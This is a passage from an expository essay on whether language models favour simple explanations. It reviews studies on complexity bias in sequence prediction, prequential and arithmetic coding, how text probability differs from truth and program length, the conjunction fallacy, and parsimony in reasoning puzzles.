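Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases...*, looked for a similar bias in language models. They built a small language of formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i, counted from zero, by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. Without loops, the language can't express every program, but they could list every formula up to a fixed size and be sure which was shortest.

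They gave these sequences to several sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and cut each one to 30 digits so that sequences with large numbers would not be at a disadvantage. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, close to what Solomonoff's prior would give. The largest version, Davinci, with 175 billion weights, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than the smallest, Ada, did.

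GPT-3 might have learned this from its training text, where lists of even numbers and squares are common. Goldblum and colleagues therefore compared trained copies of GPT-2, an older model, with untrained copies, whose weights were still random. They used a simpler language, in which the complexity of a binary string is the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. The string 000000 has complexity 1 and 010101 has complexity 2. Among strings of ten digits, untrained models produced the low-complexity ones exponentially more often.

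With strings of 100 digits, the bias in untrained models was much harder to see. Coin tosses had a mean complexity of 98.36 (slightly under 100 because the last few digits of a random string sometimes match the first few), and untrained GPT-2 models averaged about 98.0. With 100,000 strings from each source, the difference is statistically significant, but it is only about a third of a digit. Trained models averaged 60.81 for the smallest of three sizes, 48.41 for the middle and 46.34 for the largest. So training accounts for nearly all of the bias in the longer strings, and larger trained models are more biased. Part of the drop may come from trained models' tendency to get stuck repeating themselves, which would lower the complexity of their strings on this measure.

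### Why next-token training rewards compression

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called prequential coding to explain how training a language model to predict the next token amounts to training it to compress. In the two-part code described earlier, Alice sends Bob a hypothesis and then the data. In a prequential code, they agree on a learning algorithm in advance and Alice never sends the hypothesis. They proceed as follows.

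1. Alice sends the first item, encoded with the untrained model.
2. Alice and Bob each train the model on that item, and so end up with identical models.
3. Alice encodes the second item with the new model. This takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the item.
4. They both retrain on the two items, and continue in this way to the end.

Bob finishes with all the data and can train the final model himself without receiving any more bits, so the message encodes both the data and the model. Suppose Alice sends 100 items in a 50-bit message, and the final model could have encoded them at 0.2 bits each, or 20 bits in total. The other 30 bits were needed because the model was still learning, and they estimate the length of the learned rule. A learner that picks up a rule from two or three examples needs very few of these extra bits.

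A language model does much the same within a single text. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, but each prediction depends on all the tokens so far, so earlier tokens act as training examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The training loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gave each token, which is exactly the length of a prequential code. A model can therefore reduce its loss by finding rules that fit the text and finding them after fewer tokens.

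A rule's simplicity is therefore relative to the learner. The 30 bits in the example would change if Alice and Bob had agreed on another learning algorithm, and they don't include the length of the algorithm itself. An upper bound on program length would have to include the length of the learner, which for a language model includes billions of weights.

A good training objective also does not guarantee a good learner. Elmoznino and colleagues trained small transformers on families of artificial tasks, including a version of the game Mastermind where the model must infer a hidden eight-digit code from scored guesses. As a control, they trained other transformers to reproduce examples already in the context, which rewards fit without rewarding quick learning. The models trained with the usual objective did better than the controls when they had seen few examples, but the gap closed as the number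 of examples grew. The models with the usual objective also beat ordinary networks trained from scratch on the same few examples.

With many Mastermind examples, however, the ordinary networks overtook the transformers. The transformers were underfitting, meaning the rules they inferred were too crude for the data. One likely reason is that a transformer has to infer the rule in a single pass through its layers, while gradient descent can run for any number of steps. GPT-4 did even worse, predicting less accurately than a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted each score as often as it had appeared so far. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that a network trained on a huge amount of text could still fail to compress a new kind of data.

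### Teaching with the fewest examples

If a learner always chooses the shortest program that fits, a teacher who knows this can teach a concept with very few examples. In 2021, Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues used this idea in *Think Big, Teach Small* to test whether language models infer the concept with the shortest program.

The concepts are written in P3, a programming language that can express any program with only seven instructions. In P3, "o" outputs the current symbol, and "+" changes 0 to 1, 1 to a blank, and a blank to 0. The program "o+oo" turns an input of 0 into 011, since it outputs the 0, changes it to 1, and outputs that twice. If the input starts with 1, the output is just 1, followed by blanks. An English description has to list these cases separately, so a short program can have a long description in words, which is the reverse of the witch example.

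For each concept, the researchers found the smallest set of examples that ruled out every shorter program. For "o+oo", one example, in which 0 becomes 011, is enough. A learner that shared P3's ranking of programs would then answer every test question correctly. The researchers gave the examples to GPT-2, GPT-3, two systems that search for programs, and 30 human volunteers, then added five more examples in two batches.

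The largest GPT-3 had the highest average accuracy on eight concepts, above the volunteers'. It was also tested on 300 concepts.

| Examples given | 1–2 instructions | 3–4 instructions | 5–6 instructions | 7–8 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | 37% | 20% | 7% | 10% |
| Two more | 47% | 39% | 19% | 19% |
| Five more | 75% | 47% | 30% | 22% |

GPT-3 did not always choose the shortest P3 program, or the top row would be 100% throughout. Its accuracy still fell as the programs got longer, even though P3 looks nothing like English or the inside of a transformer. That is some evidence for a shared notion of simplicity, but longer programs may also be harder to carry out once a learner has found them. GPT-3 did particularly badly on concepts with loops, and larger versions were not consistently better than smaller ones.

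The volunteers also explained each concept in words, and their correct explanations tended to be longer for concepts with longer programs. Agreement between the two lengths is more likely here than in Heinlein's example, because every concept is about printing a few digits.

### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Two papers from 2026 show how a bias towards short rules can lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits were coloured, and the colour often, but not always, matched the right answer. Colour is easier and quicker to learn than the shapes of digits.

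A two-part code predicts that the choice between them depends on the amount of data. Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty about each answer, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.3. With 1,000 images, the total is 700 bits for the colour rule and 1,300 for the shape rule. With 10,000 images, the totals are 6,100 and 4,000. The totals are equal at 3,000 images, where a network that compresses well should switch from colour to shape.

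The networks switched gradually, at about the predicted points. Across many versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. In another version, each image also carried one of many random watermarks, which helped predict the answer only if the network had memorised them. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on a large amount.

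Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits a rule takes to describe with a prequential code, training networks on the rule and recording how quickly they learned it. The experiment therefore uses how fast similar networks learn each rule to predict which one a network will choose. It is good evidence that networks trade ease of learning against fit, but it did not measure the length of any program.

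*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives a small example of a shortcut. A learner has to recognise strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and it sees every string of up to four digits. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that compares the two blocks, and it fits every string the learner has seen, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

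*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares two transformers trained on nested arithmetic problems with answers from 0 to 9. One learned to write all its intermediate steps in a single growing text, called a chain of thought. The other, the recursive model, opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. The chain-of-thought model could therefore pick up accidental patterns, such as an earlier value in the text that always happened to equal the final answer. Both models were nearly perfect on problems of the length they had trained on. On problems whose worked solutions were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the chain-of-thought model got 14.2% right, little better than guessing, while the recursive model got 99.6%. The paper attributes the failure to simplicity bias, because the chain-of-thought model could represent the correct rule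 but a shorter rule fitted the training problems just as well.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity and program length

Constant strings and strings that repeat a short block are simple in all the languages used in these studies. For almost all other strings, simplicity can depend on the language, because the invariance theorem only guarantees that a string's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant. For strings of 128 digits, that constant may be larger than the complexities themselves.

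Lempel-Ziv complexity can be far from program length. For example, a short program can print any number of binary digits of pi, but the digits contain no repetition that a zip program could exploit, so their Lempel-Ziv complexity is about as high as that of coin tosses. Even a strong bias towards strings with low Lempel-Ziv complexity would therefore not lead a network to favour pi. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, but any computable measure will miss some short programs.

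Program length also doesn't measure running time, which restricts what a network can compute. A transformer performs a limited amount of computation for each token, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents it from carrying out many algorithms with short programs. For example, a short program can compute the millionth digit of pi, but it takes many steps. A network that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps can't run that program, however strongly it favours short programs.

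These experiments therefore support the claim that networks favour patterns that are regular in obvious ways and that they can compute and learn quickly. This claim is narrower than the one about Solomonoff's prior because, although many such patterns have short programs, many short programs produce patterns that lack these properties.

### Simple without being short

The mathematician Daniel Murfet's deeper objection is that Bayesian learning in neural networks favours solutions that occupy a large region of the space of possible weights, rather than simply favouring short descriptions.

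If a model has a single weight w and its loss, a measure of error, is w², then w has to be within 0.001 of zero to keep the loss below one in a million. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere within about 0.03 of zero. The second range is about 32 times as wide, so the weight takes about five fewer bits to specify. In singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models like neural networks, the learning coefficient λ measures this difference in required precision. It is 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for a weight that doesn't affect the loss. With n observations, the penalty for complexity is about λ log n, so a model with many weights can have a small penalty if most of them need little precision.

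*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) applies this theory to computer programs. It places programs in a continuous space by allowing the machine to misread each symbol of the code with some probability. Two programs that always give the same outputs may then differ in what happens after a misreading. Suppose one program fails whenever the machine misreads a certain symbol, while another can recover from one such error. As errors become more likely, the loss rises more slowly for the second program, so it has low loss over more of the nearby space and a Bayesian learner gives it more weight. An ordinary symbol can add 1/2 to λ, but one that the machine can safely misread once adds at most 1/3. If these amounts add up, fourteen symbols of the second kind add at most 14/3, less than the 5 that ten ordinary symbols can add, so the longer program counts as simpler.

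Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) show in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that λ can still be interpreted as a description length. They prove that a two-part code exists in which describing the model takes about λ log n. The code gives short names to hypotheses that fill a lot of weight space, so the network's design serves as the description language. They also estimated λ for the Pythia family of language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and tested how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose past a set limit. Models with a larger λ generally tolerated less rounding, and the relation was close to linear over much of training.

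Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect λ to Solomonoff's prior. They construct a single program that chooses the network's weights at random, with increasing precision, and uses them to generate data. Solomonoff's prior sums over every program, including this one, so the code length under it can exceed the network's by at most a constant, which covers the description of the network's design. Data with a short code under the network must therefore also have a fairly short code under Solomonoff's prior. The reverse does not hold, since the digits of pi can have a short code under Solomonoff's prior but need a long one under the network.

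These theorems are about an ideal Bayesian learner, but real networks learn by gradient descent. Mingard's experiments suggest that gradient descent behaves similarly to a Bayesian learner in small networks. This is encouraging, but small networks are very different from large language models.

### From number sequences to explanations

A model that continues 010101 correctly needs a rule that produces digits. "A witch did it" produces no digits, so the model's success is no evidence of how it would rate that explanation.

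The same bias does apply to the sentence as a sequence of tokens. But in that case, a short code for "witch" reflects how often people write about witches, not how complex a witch would be.

A model can also predict a pattern well without explaining it well. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues tried many prompts but could not get good explanations from GPT-3, even for concepts whose outputs it predicted well. We can infer little about current models from that failure, but it does mean that accurate predictions alone don't show that a model can state the rule behind them.

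A bias towards simple sequences can make an answer worse. GPT-3 was asked to complete a riddle that says Mary's father has five daughters and names four of them, so the fifth is Mary. It usually answered correctly when the four names were ordinary. But when they were Ba, Baba, Bababa and Babababa, it continued the pattern and answered Bababababa.

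## What does a language model measure when it scores a sentence?

The number of bits a model needs to encode "a witch did it" depends on how often people write such things. Anyone who ranks hypotheses by these bit counts needs to know how the model's predictions determine them, and how much they can differ from program length and from the probability that a hypothesis is true.

### From token probabilities to bits

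Suppose a model has read "The ship" and gives the next word, "sank", a probability of 1/4. It then gives "in" 1/2, "a" 1/4 and "storm" 1/8. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of these, 1/256. In bits, the four words cost 2, 1, 2 and 3, a total of 8. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the general rule as

L(x) = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where each term is the cost of one token given all the tokens before it.

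Arithmetic coding turns this number into a message. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes it as narrowing an interval step by step. If Alice wants to send the four words to Bob, who has the same model, they proceed as follows.

1. Alice divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. "Sank" gets a quarter of it, say from 0.25 to 0.5.
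2. She divides that quarter in the same way and keeps the half that belongs to "in". After "a" and "storm" she has an interval 1/256 wide, which starts at, say, 0.34375.
3. She sends enough binary digits to pick out that interval. Here the eight digits 01011000 are enough.
4. Bob makes the same divisions with his copy of the model. The number falls in the part for "sank", then in the part for "in", and so on until he has all four words.

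Intervals rarely line up with binary digits this neatly, but *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) says the message is still within about a bit of the ideal length. It also notes that compression can make very unusual strings longer. Because the ideal length is also the training loss, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) calls ordinary language-model training a "maximum-compression objective".

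### The program that prints the sentence

Eight bits are enough only because Bob already has the model. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, states what this implies about program length:

K_U(x | c) ≤ L_M(x | c) + O(1)

Here x is the text, c is the text before it, L_M is the text code length under model M, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on x. U is a reference machine with the model, the tokenizer and the arithmetic coder built in. On that machine, Alice's message is a program that outputs the sentence, so the shortest program can't be much longer than the message.

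On a machine without the model, the program has to contain it. The bound then becomes −log₂ P(x) + K(P), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for the model's probabilities. For the seven-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, stored without further compression, that adds 112 billion bits, which makes the bound useless for a short sentence. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that the model's size becomes negligible when spread over enough text. It also cancels when we compare two sentences under the same model, but we are then comparing two upper bounds, either of which could be far too high. For example, writing a page of English backwards hardly changes its program length, because a short program can reverse the letters, but it may greatly increase the text code length.

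The bound is also limited to programs that print the words "A witch did it" and doesn't cover programs that simulate a witch. Yudkowsky's claim that Maxwell's equations are simpler than Thor is about simulation, so the code length a model assigns to text can't confirm or refute it, however good the model is.

Hu instead uses code lengths to sort texts into groups. The model encodes a text with each group's other members as the prompt, and the text goes to the group that gives the shortest code. If a recipe takes 300 bits after other recipes and 420 after court judgments, it goes with the recipes. Hu proposes a similar method for finding where a document changes from, say, a story to technical notes. It tries every possible break, encodes the two sides under different prompts, and keeps the break with the smallest total code length.

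In both methods the prompt plays the part of the hypothesis, and the score is L(D|H), the length of the data given the hypothesis. This suggests a fairer test of the witch. Instead of scoring the sentence "A witch did it", we could place it before a sequence of digits and count how many bits it saves on them. (Alternating digits would make a poor test, because a model picks up that pattern by itself after a few repetitions, and even the correct hypothesis would save very little.)

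### Nine common words against three rare ones

Text code length and verbal length often rank sentences differently. Suppose a model encodes the nine words of "He went to the shop to buy some milk" in 6, 6, 1, 2, 5, 3, 2, 3 and 4 bits, a total of 32, and the three words of "Quokkas abhor kvass" in 20, 14 and 18 bits, a total of 52. The second sentence has a third as many words but takes 20 more bits, so the model assigns it about a millionth of the probability. I made up these figures, but *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured the effect of rare words in real models. It varied how common the words in test sentences were and divided each sentence's log probability by its number of words to control for length. In every base model tested, sentences with rarer words had lower log probability per word.

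Some of this penalty is reasonable, since rare things tend to have rare names. But quokkas are common on Rottnest Island in Australia, so the 20 bits would be a poor guide to the chance of meeting one there.

### Why a probable sentence need not be true

People breathe constantly but seldom write that somebody breathed, because readers take it for granted. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses this example to explain reporting bias, the gap between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world. People also rarely write that a banana is yellow, and Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green.

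Hu and colleagues found a case in which the likelihood of the message affected a sentence's probability more than its grammar did. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people mostly write about one moon.

A word can also gain probability just by being related to its context. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about impossible events, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", with sentences about events that are merely odd, such as the same sentence ending in "explorer". They tested 35 base models, which have had no training in following instructions. When the impossible ending was related to the context and the possible one was not, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half of the time. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The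 same effect may partly explain why a fairy-tale opening makes the witch sentence more probable.

Common falsehoods also get higher scores. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models repeat falsehoods that are common among people, as expected from a training objective with "no prior toward truth".

Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to distinguish three things that a probability of "heads" might mean.

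- As a prediction of text, the number reflects how people write about coins. Models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt states that the coin is fair.
- As a best answer, "heads" should get a probability of 1. Someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads on 60% of the tosses is right only 52% of the time.
- As an estimate about the coin, it should be 0.6.

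Training on ordinary text pushes a model towards the first of these and training on good answers pushes it towards the second, but neither kind of training targets the third.

### One proposition, many sentences

A proposition can usually be put into words in many ways, and a model divides its probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and gave the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose a question has two answer options, "computer" and "typewriter", and a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.25, "PC" 0.2 and "typewriter" 0.3. "Typewriter" is then the more probable option, even though the model gives the idea of a computer 0.45 in total.

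*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this effect by adding up the probability of each answer option's synonyms across all the options. It also shows that regrouping synonyms can't change the winner if the strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. In my example, the outside strings have 0.45 and the gap is 0.05, so regrouping could change the winner. If "computer" had 0.6 and "typewriter" 0.2, the outside strings would have 0.2 and the gap would be 0.4, so "computer" would win regardless.

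For a hypothesis, this adds bits that have nothing to do with what it claims. If a proposition has 1,024 equally likely wordings, each wording takes 10 bits more to encode than the proposition as a whole. A long, detailed hypothesis usually has more possible wordings than a short one, so some of its extra bits come only from the choice of words.

Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases would solve the problem if we could list them, but Wagner and Abend point out that it is often unclear what a string should count towards. "Probably heads", for instance, is not quite a paraphrase of "heads". Holtzman and colleagues instead adjust each answer's score for how probable the answer already was in that kind of task. If "kvass" normally takes 18 bits to encode but only 4 after a question about Russian drinks, its score is the difference, 14 bits. This correction removes most of the penalty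 for rare words, but the score then mostly measures the connection between question and answer rather than simplicity.

### Asking for a number instead

Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state a probability in its answer. If the model's answer gives heads a 60% chance, that number describes the coin, so the probability is no longer split among paraphrases of "heads". But the number can still change with how the question is asked.

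Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that something would go well and, separately, for the chance that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged about 117% for GLM-4.7-flash and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model repeated the relevant rate correctly when the scenario stated it, so the error arises when a model has to form its own estimate.

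Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on a harder rule. If a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and its report is true with probability 0.9 when it is careful and 0.4 when it is careless, then the report should be true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked the models for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer for the overall probability with the one calculated from the parts. The average difference was under two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

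Other models did worse, for different reasons. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average difference, equivalent to about six points near 50%. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's differences mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the error. Gemini's differences scattered just as widely, but around values other than zero, and averaging would not correct that offset.

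### The conjunction fallacy

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that "Linda is a bank teller" or that "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Many people chose the second, but it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

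The problem is a useful test because the correct answer is also the shorter one. A model that always preferred shorter statements, or ones with fewer assumptions, would get every problem of this kind right, so each error is evidence against such a preference. A correct answer is much weaker evidence for one, because the model might know the rule.

Text probabilities can produce the same mistake of ranking a conjunction above one of its parts. Adding tokens to a string never raises its probability, so the opening words "Linda is a bank teller" are at least as probable as any longer text that begins with them. But a finished sentence includes a full stop, and the longer sentence doesn't have one after "teller". Suppose that after those words a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a full stop and 0.2 to "and is active in the feminist movement" followed by a full stop. The longer sentence is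 then twice as probable and takes one bit less to encode.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the stated probabilities of earlier models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways, much as people's do. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. On the original type of problem, Jev chose the correct answer in all 500 trials. On an edited version with the same logic, it chose the wrong answer in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. They then wrote 30 new problems and ran each 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of the responses, with eleven problems right every time and nine wrong every time.

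The perfect score on the original suggests that familiarity helps, though Imperatrice and colleagues caution that it does not prove Jev had memorised the problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports a similar pattern in eight language models, which solved 96% of standard probability exercises but only 59% of counterintuitive ones. Their performance fell by more than 20% when familiar problems were disguised.

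A model may make these errors because it judges how well each statement fits the description and neglects the prior. Suppose 5% of bank tellers are active feminists, and Linda's description fits 40% of those but only 2% of other tellers. It then fits 3.9% of tellers overall. The detailed statement makes the description about ten times as likely as the plain one does, but its prior is 20 times lower, so it ends up about half as probable. A reasoner who looked only at fit would choose the detailed statement, just as such a reasoner in the first section concluded that all fair coins are fixed. Neglecting the prior can't explain all of Jev's errors, because Jev was right in 52% of the responses when the plain statement came first and in 40% when the detailed one did, and the order of the options doesn't affect fit.

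The fallacy is also far from universal. Cho and Koshiyama asked five chat models for numerical probabilities on 50 conjunction items, and the models broke the rule in at most 10% of cases. Potash's test included claims that are true only if all their parts are. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to rate such claims higher than its own estimates of the parts implied, which fits the conjunction fallacy, but Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate them lower. The results for Jev are strong evidence that it has no fixed preference for the shorter statement. The evidence is weaker for chat models, because most of their answers were correct and several preferences would produce those answers.

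### Token length in place of program length

Barber and colleagues, whose method the first section introduced, use a simpler measure than text code length. They count the tokens in each hypothesis, which makes a rare token as cheap as a common one. If L is a hypothesis's length, and L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the set, its score is

S = (1 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)) × accuracy

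For example, three hypotheses of 20, 30 and 40 tokens might predict 60%, 90% and 100% of the cells correctly. Their first factors are 1, 0.5 and 0, so their scores are 0.6, 0.45 and 0, which ranks them from least to most accurate.

The ranking also depends on which other hypotheses are in the set. If we add a useless hypothesis of 220 tokens, the first three scores become 0.6, 0.855 and 0.9, and the perfect hypothesis ranks first, even though the three hypotheses and the data are unchanged.

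If each token counts as one bit, Solomonoff's weights, 2 to the power of minus the length, penalize the perfect 30-token hypothesis much more heavily. Every ten extra tokens divide the weight by 1,024, and an accuracy of 1.0 instead of 0.6 can't make up for that. But Solomonoff's prior is meant to be combined with a likelihood, which multiplies a probability for every cell, whereas accuracy is an average.

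For a proper two-part code, suppose there are 100 training cells and ten colours, and each hypothesis gives its predicted colour a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. A cell that the hypothesis predicts wrongly then takes about 6.3 more bits to encode than one it predicts correctly. The last column below adds these extra bits to the length of the hypothesis, leaving out 15 bits that all three hypotheses share.

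| Length | Accuracy | Barber and colleagues' score | 2^(−length) × accuracy, relative to the first | Two-part total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 274 bits |
| 30 tokens | 0.9 | 0.45 | about 1/683 | 93 bits |
| 40 tokens | 1.0 | 0 | about 1/629,000 | 40 bits |

With a proper likelihood, the perfect hypothesis wins easily, even though the penalty for length is exponential. It keeps winning as long as a token takes less than about 6.3 bits. Tokens in the ship example averaged two bits. A code that treated 100,000 possible tokens as equally likely would need about 17 bits for each, and the 30-token hypothesis would then win. A token count alone doesn't determine how much to penalize extra words relative to errors, but researchers have estimated this from data by fitting word-count priors to human judgments.

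Barber and colleagues' formula may penalise length slightly less than it appears to. They describe the brevity score as "clipped", and the lowest weights they report for two of the tasks are 0.021 and 0.008, not zero. The formula still clearly favours brevity. In a puzzle where shapes move to the centre of the grid, the short hypothesis "Unique shape rotates 90° counterclockwise" received a weight of 0.183, slightly more than the 0.181 for the hypothesis that best fitted the training examples.

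They compared their method with a version of Bayesian model averaging that gives all hypotheses equal priors and weights them only by likelihood. It gave the rotation hypothesis a weight of 0.033 and the best-fitting hypothesis 0.242. Both methods then predicted a held-out grid.

| Puzzle | Barber and colleagues' method | Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting columns, 6 hypotheses | 64% | 48% |
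| Moving to the centre, 6 hypotheses | 100% | 100% |
| Shifting columns, 20 hypotheses | 60% | 64% |

Each grid has 25 cells, so the first difference is four cells and the last is one. That is too little to show that either method predicts better. Barber and colleagues also report that their method was less confident when the hypotheses were poor, which they attribute to its preference for simplicity. But the methods treat errors differently, as well as length. One more wrong cell changes average accuracy little but can make a likelihood many times smaller, so the lower confidence may come entirely from using accuracy. Using the same likelihood in both methods could distinguish between the two explanations.

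It is also unclear whether the method penalises long rules or long descriptions of objects. For each hypothesis, GPT-4 wrote a general rule and then notes on what happens to individual objects, and the token count covers both. In the puzzle about moving to the centre, Barber and colleagues say that their method chose a shorter hypothesis than Bayesian model averaging did. But as printed, the general rule their method chose has ten words, and the one Bayesian model averaging chose has eight. A hypothesis with a shorter rule could therefore lose weight because GPT-4 wrote longer notes for it.

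## Do language models choose the simplest explanation when they reason?

We can't tell from the probability a model assigns to a sentence which explanation it will give when asked. Sun and Saparov asked models for explanations, using the puzzles about invented creatures from the first section. The models usually gave the simplest explanation in small puzzles. In larger ones, they often gave explanations that worked but assumed more than necessary.

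### Explaining why Amy is rainy

In one of the smaller puzzles, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist of no particular kind. The model is then given the observation that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy, and has to supply the missing facts that would explain it. The best answer is "Dalpists are rainy." The creatures have made-up names so that a model can't answer using facts about cats or tigers from its training data.

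A program generates each puzzle by building a tree of kinds, which can have properties, members and subkinds. Taller trees make harder puzzles. The program then hides some of the facts, which Sun and Saparov call axioms, and produces about three observations for each hidden axiom. A hidden axiom may give a kind a property ("Dalpists are rainy"), put somebody in a kind ("Jerry is a dalpist") or place one kind inside another ("Dalpists are rompuses").

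Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share that exactly match the hidden axioms, which are by design the simplest explanation. An answer of "Rompuses are rainy", "Sarpers are rainy" and "Jerry is rainy" would therefore count toward weak accuracy but not strong accuracy, as would an answer that just repeated the three observations.

The quality score gives partial credit. For instance, the rival answer in Sun and Saparov's example from the first section scored 0.67. The table gives more detail on that example and shows how often the proofs of the observations use each hypothesis.

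| Hypothesis | Uses in the best answer | Uses in a rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 | 3 |
| All rodents are mammals | 3 | not included |
| All rats are mammals | not included | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | not included | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | not included | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |
| Average per hypothesis | 3 | 2 |

An answer that listed only the observations would use each hypothesis once, a third as often as the best answer, and score 0.33. Answers score zero if they leave any observation unexplained.

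To check the score against human judgment, Sun and Saparov showed three people with graduate degrees 100 puzzles, each with three candidate answers. The highest-scoring answer matched the majority's choice in 79% of cases, compared with 51% for a rule based on answer length and 33% for guessing. The instructions told participants to pick a concise answer, so the result doesn't show that people prefer concise answers unprompted. Sun and Saparov also conclude that models fall short of "human-level parsimony", but the participants only chose between answers and didn't write their own.

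### How seven models did

Sun and Saparov tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, o3 and GPT-4o, along with Llama3-70B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Each model answered 100 puzzles per setting.

With one hidden axiom and a tree of height 1, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores fell as the trees grew taller, and they fell more for some types of axiom than for others. At height 4, Gemma3-27B explained all the observations in nearly half of the puzzles about which kind an individual belongs to, but in only about 10% of those about which kind is a subtype of another. The first type may be easier because a model can look up which kind has the right property and ignore the rest of the tree.

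Puzzles with several hidden axioms were much harder. For every model except GPT-4o, accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2, even though the average number of hidden axioms rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 and the number of stated facts from 9 to 14. At height 4, a puzzle has about 47 stated facts and between six and seven hidden axioms. All the models still explained everything in at least 20% of these puzzles, but their strong accuracy and quality scores were very low.

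One of the three kinds of help Sun and Saparov tried was to put eight solved puzzles in the prompt, with a proof of each observation. When the solved puzzles had trees as tall as the new one, strong accuracy and quality improved at heights 3 and 4. Solved puzzles with height-1 trees made no significant difference, so seeing a few examples of simple explanations was not enough.

Reasoning helped more with explaining the observations than with explaining them simply. GPT-5.4 and o3, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did better than Llama3-70B at every tree height. Prompting models to map out the tree before proposing anything generally worked better than just telling them to think step by step. But even when weak accuracy was nearly perfect, strong accuracy was clearly lower, and it fell faster as the trees grew.

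The third kind of help was extra training on the puzzles, which raised the strong accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 percentage points at height 1 and by 1.5 at height 4.

### Unnecessary hypotheses

Sun and Saparov read 200 of the answers and found four common errors.

- Some answers include an unnecessary hypothesis. One model wrote "Every gomper is rainy" and then "Every dropant is rainy", although the puzzle states that dropants are gompers.
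- Some repeat an observation as its own explanation, such as "Shirley is a borpin".
- Some reverse a relationship, so that "Dalpists are rompuses" becomes "Rompuses are dalpists".
- Some mention things that aren't in the puzzle. One answer made Mary a "dolphant", which is not a kind of creature in her world.

When GPT-4o sorted a larger set of answers into these types, unnecessary hypotheses were the most common error at every height.

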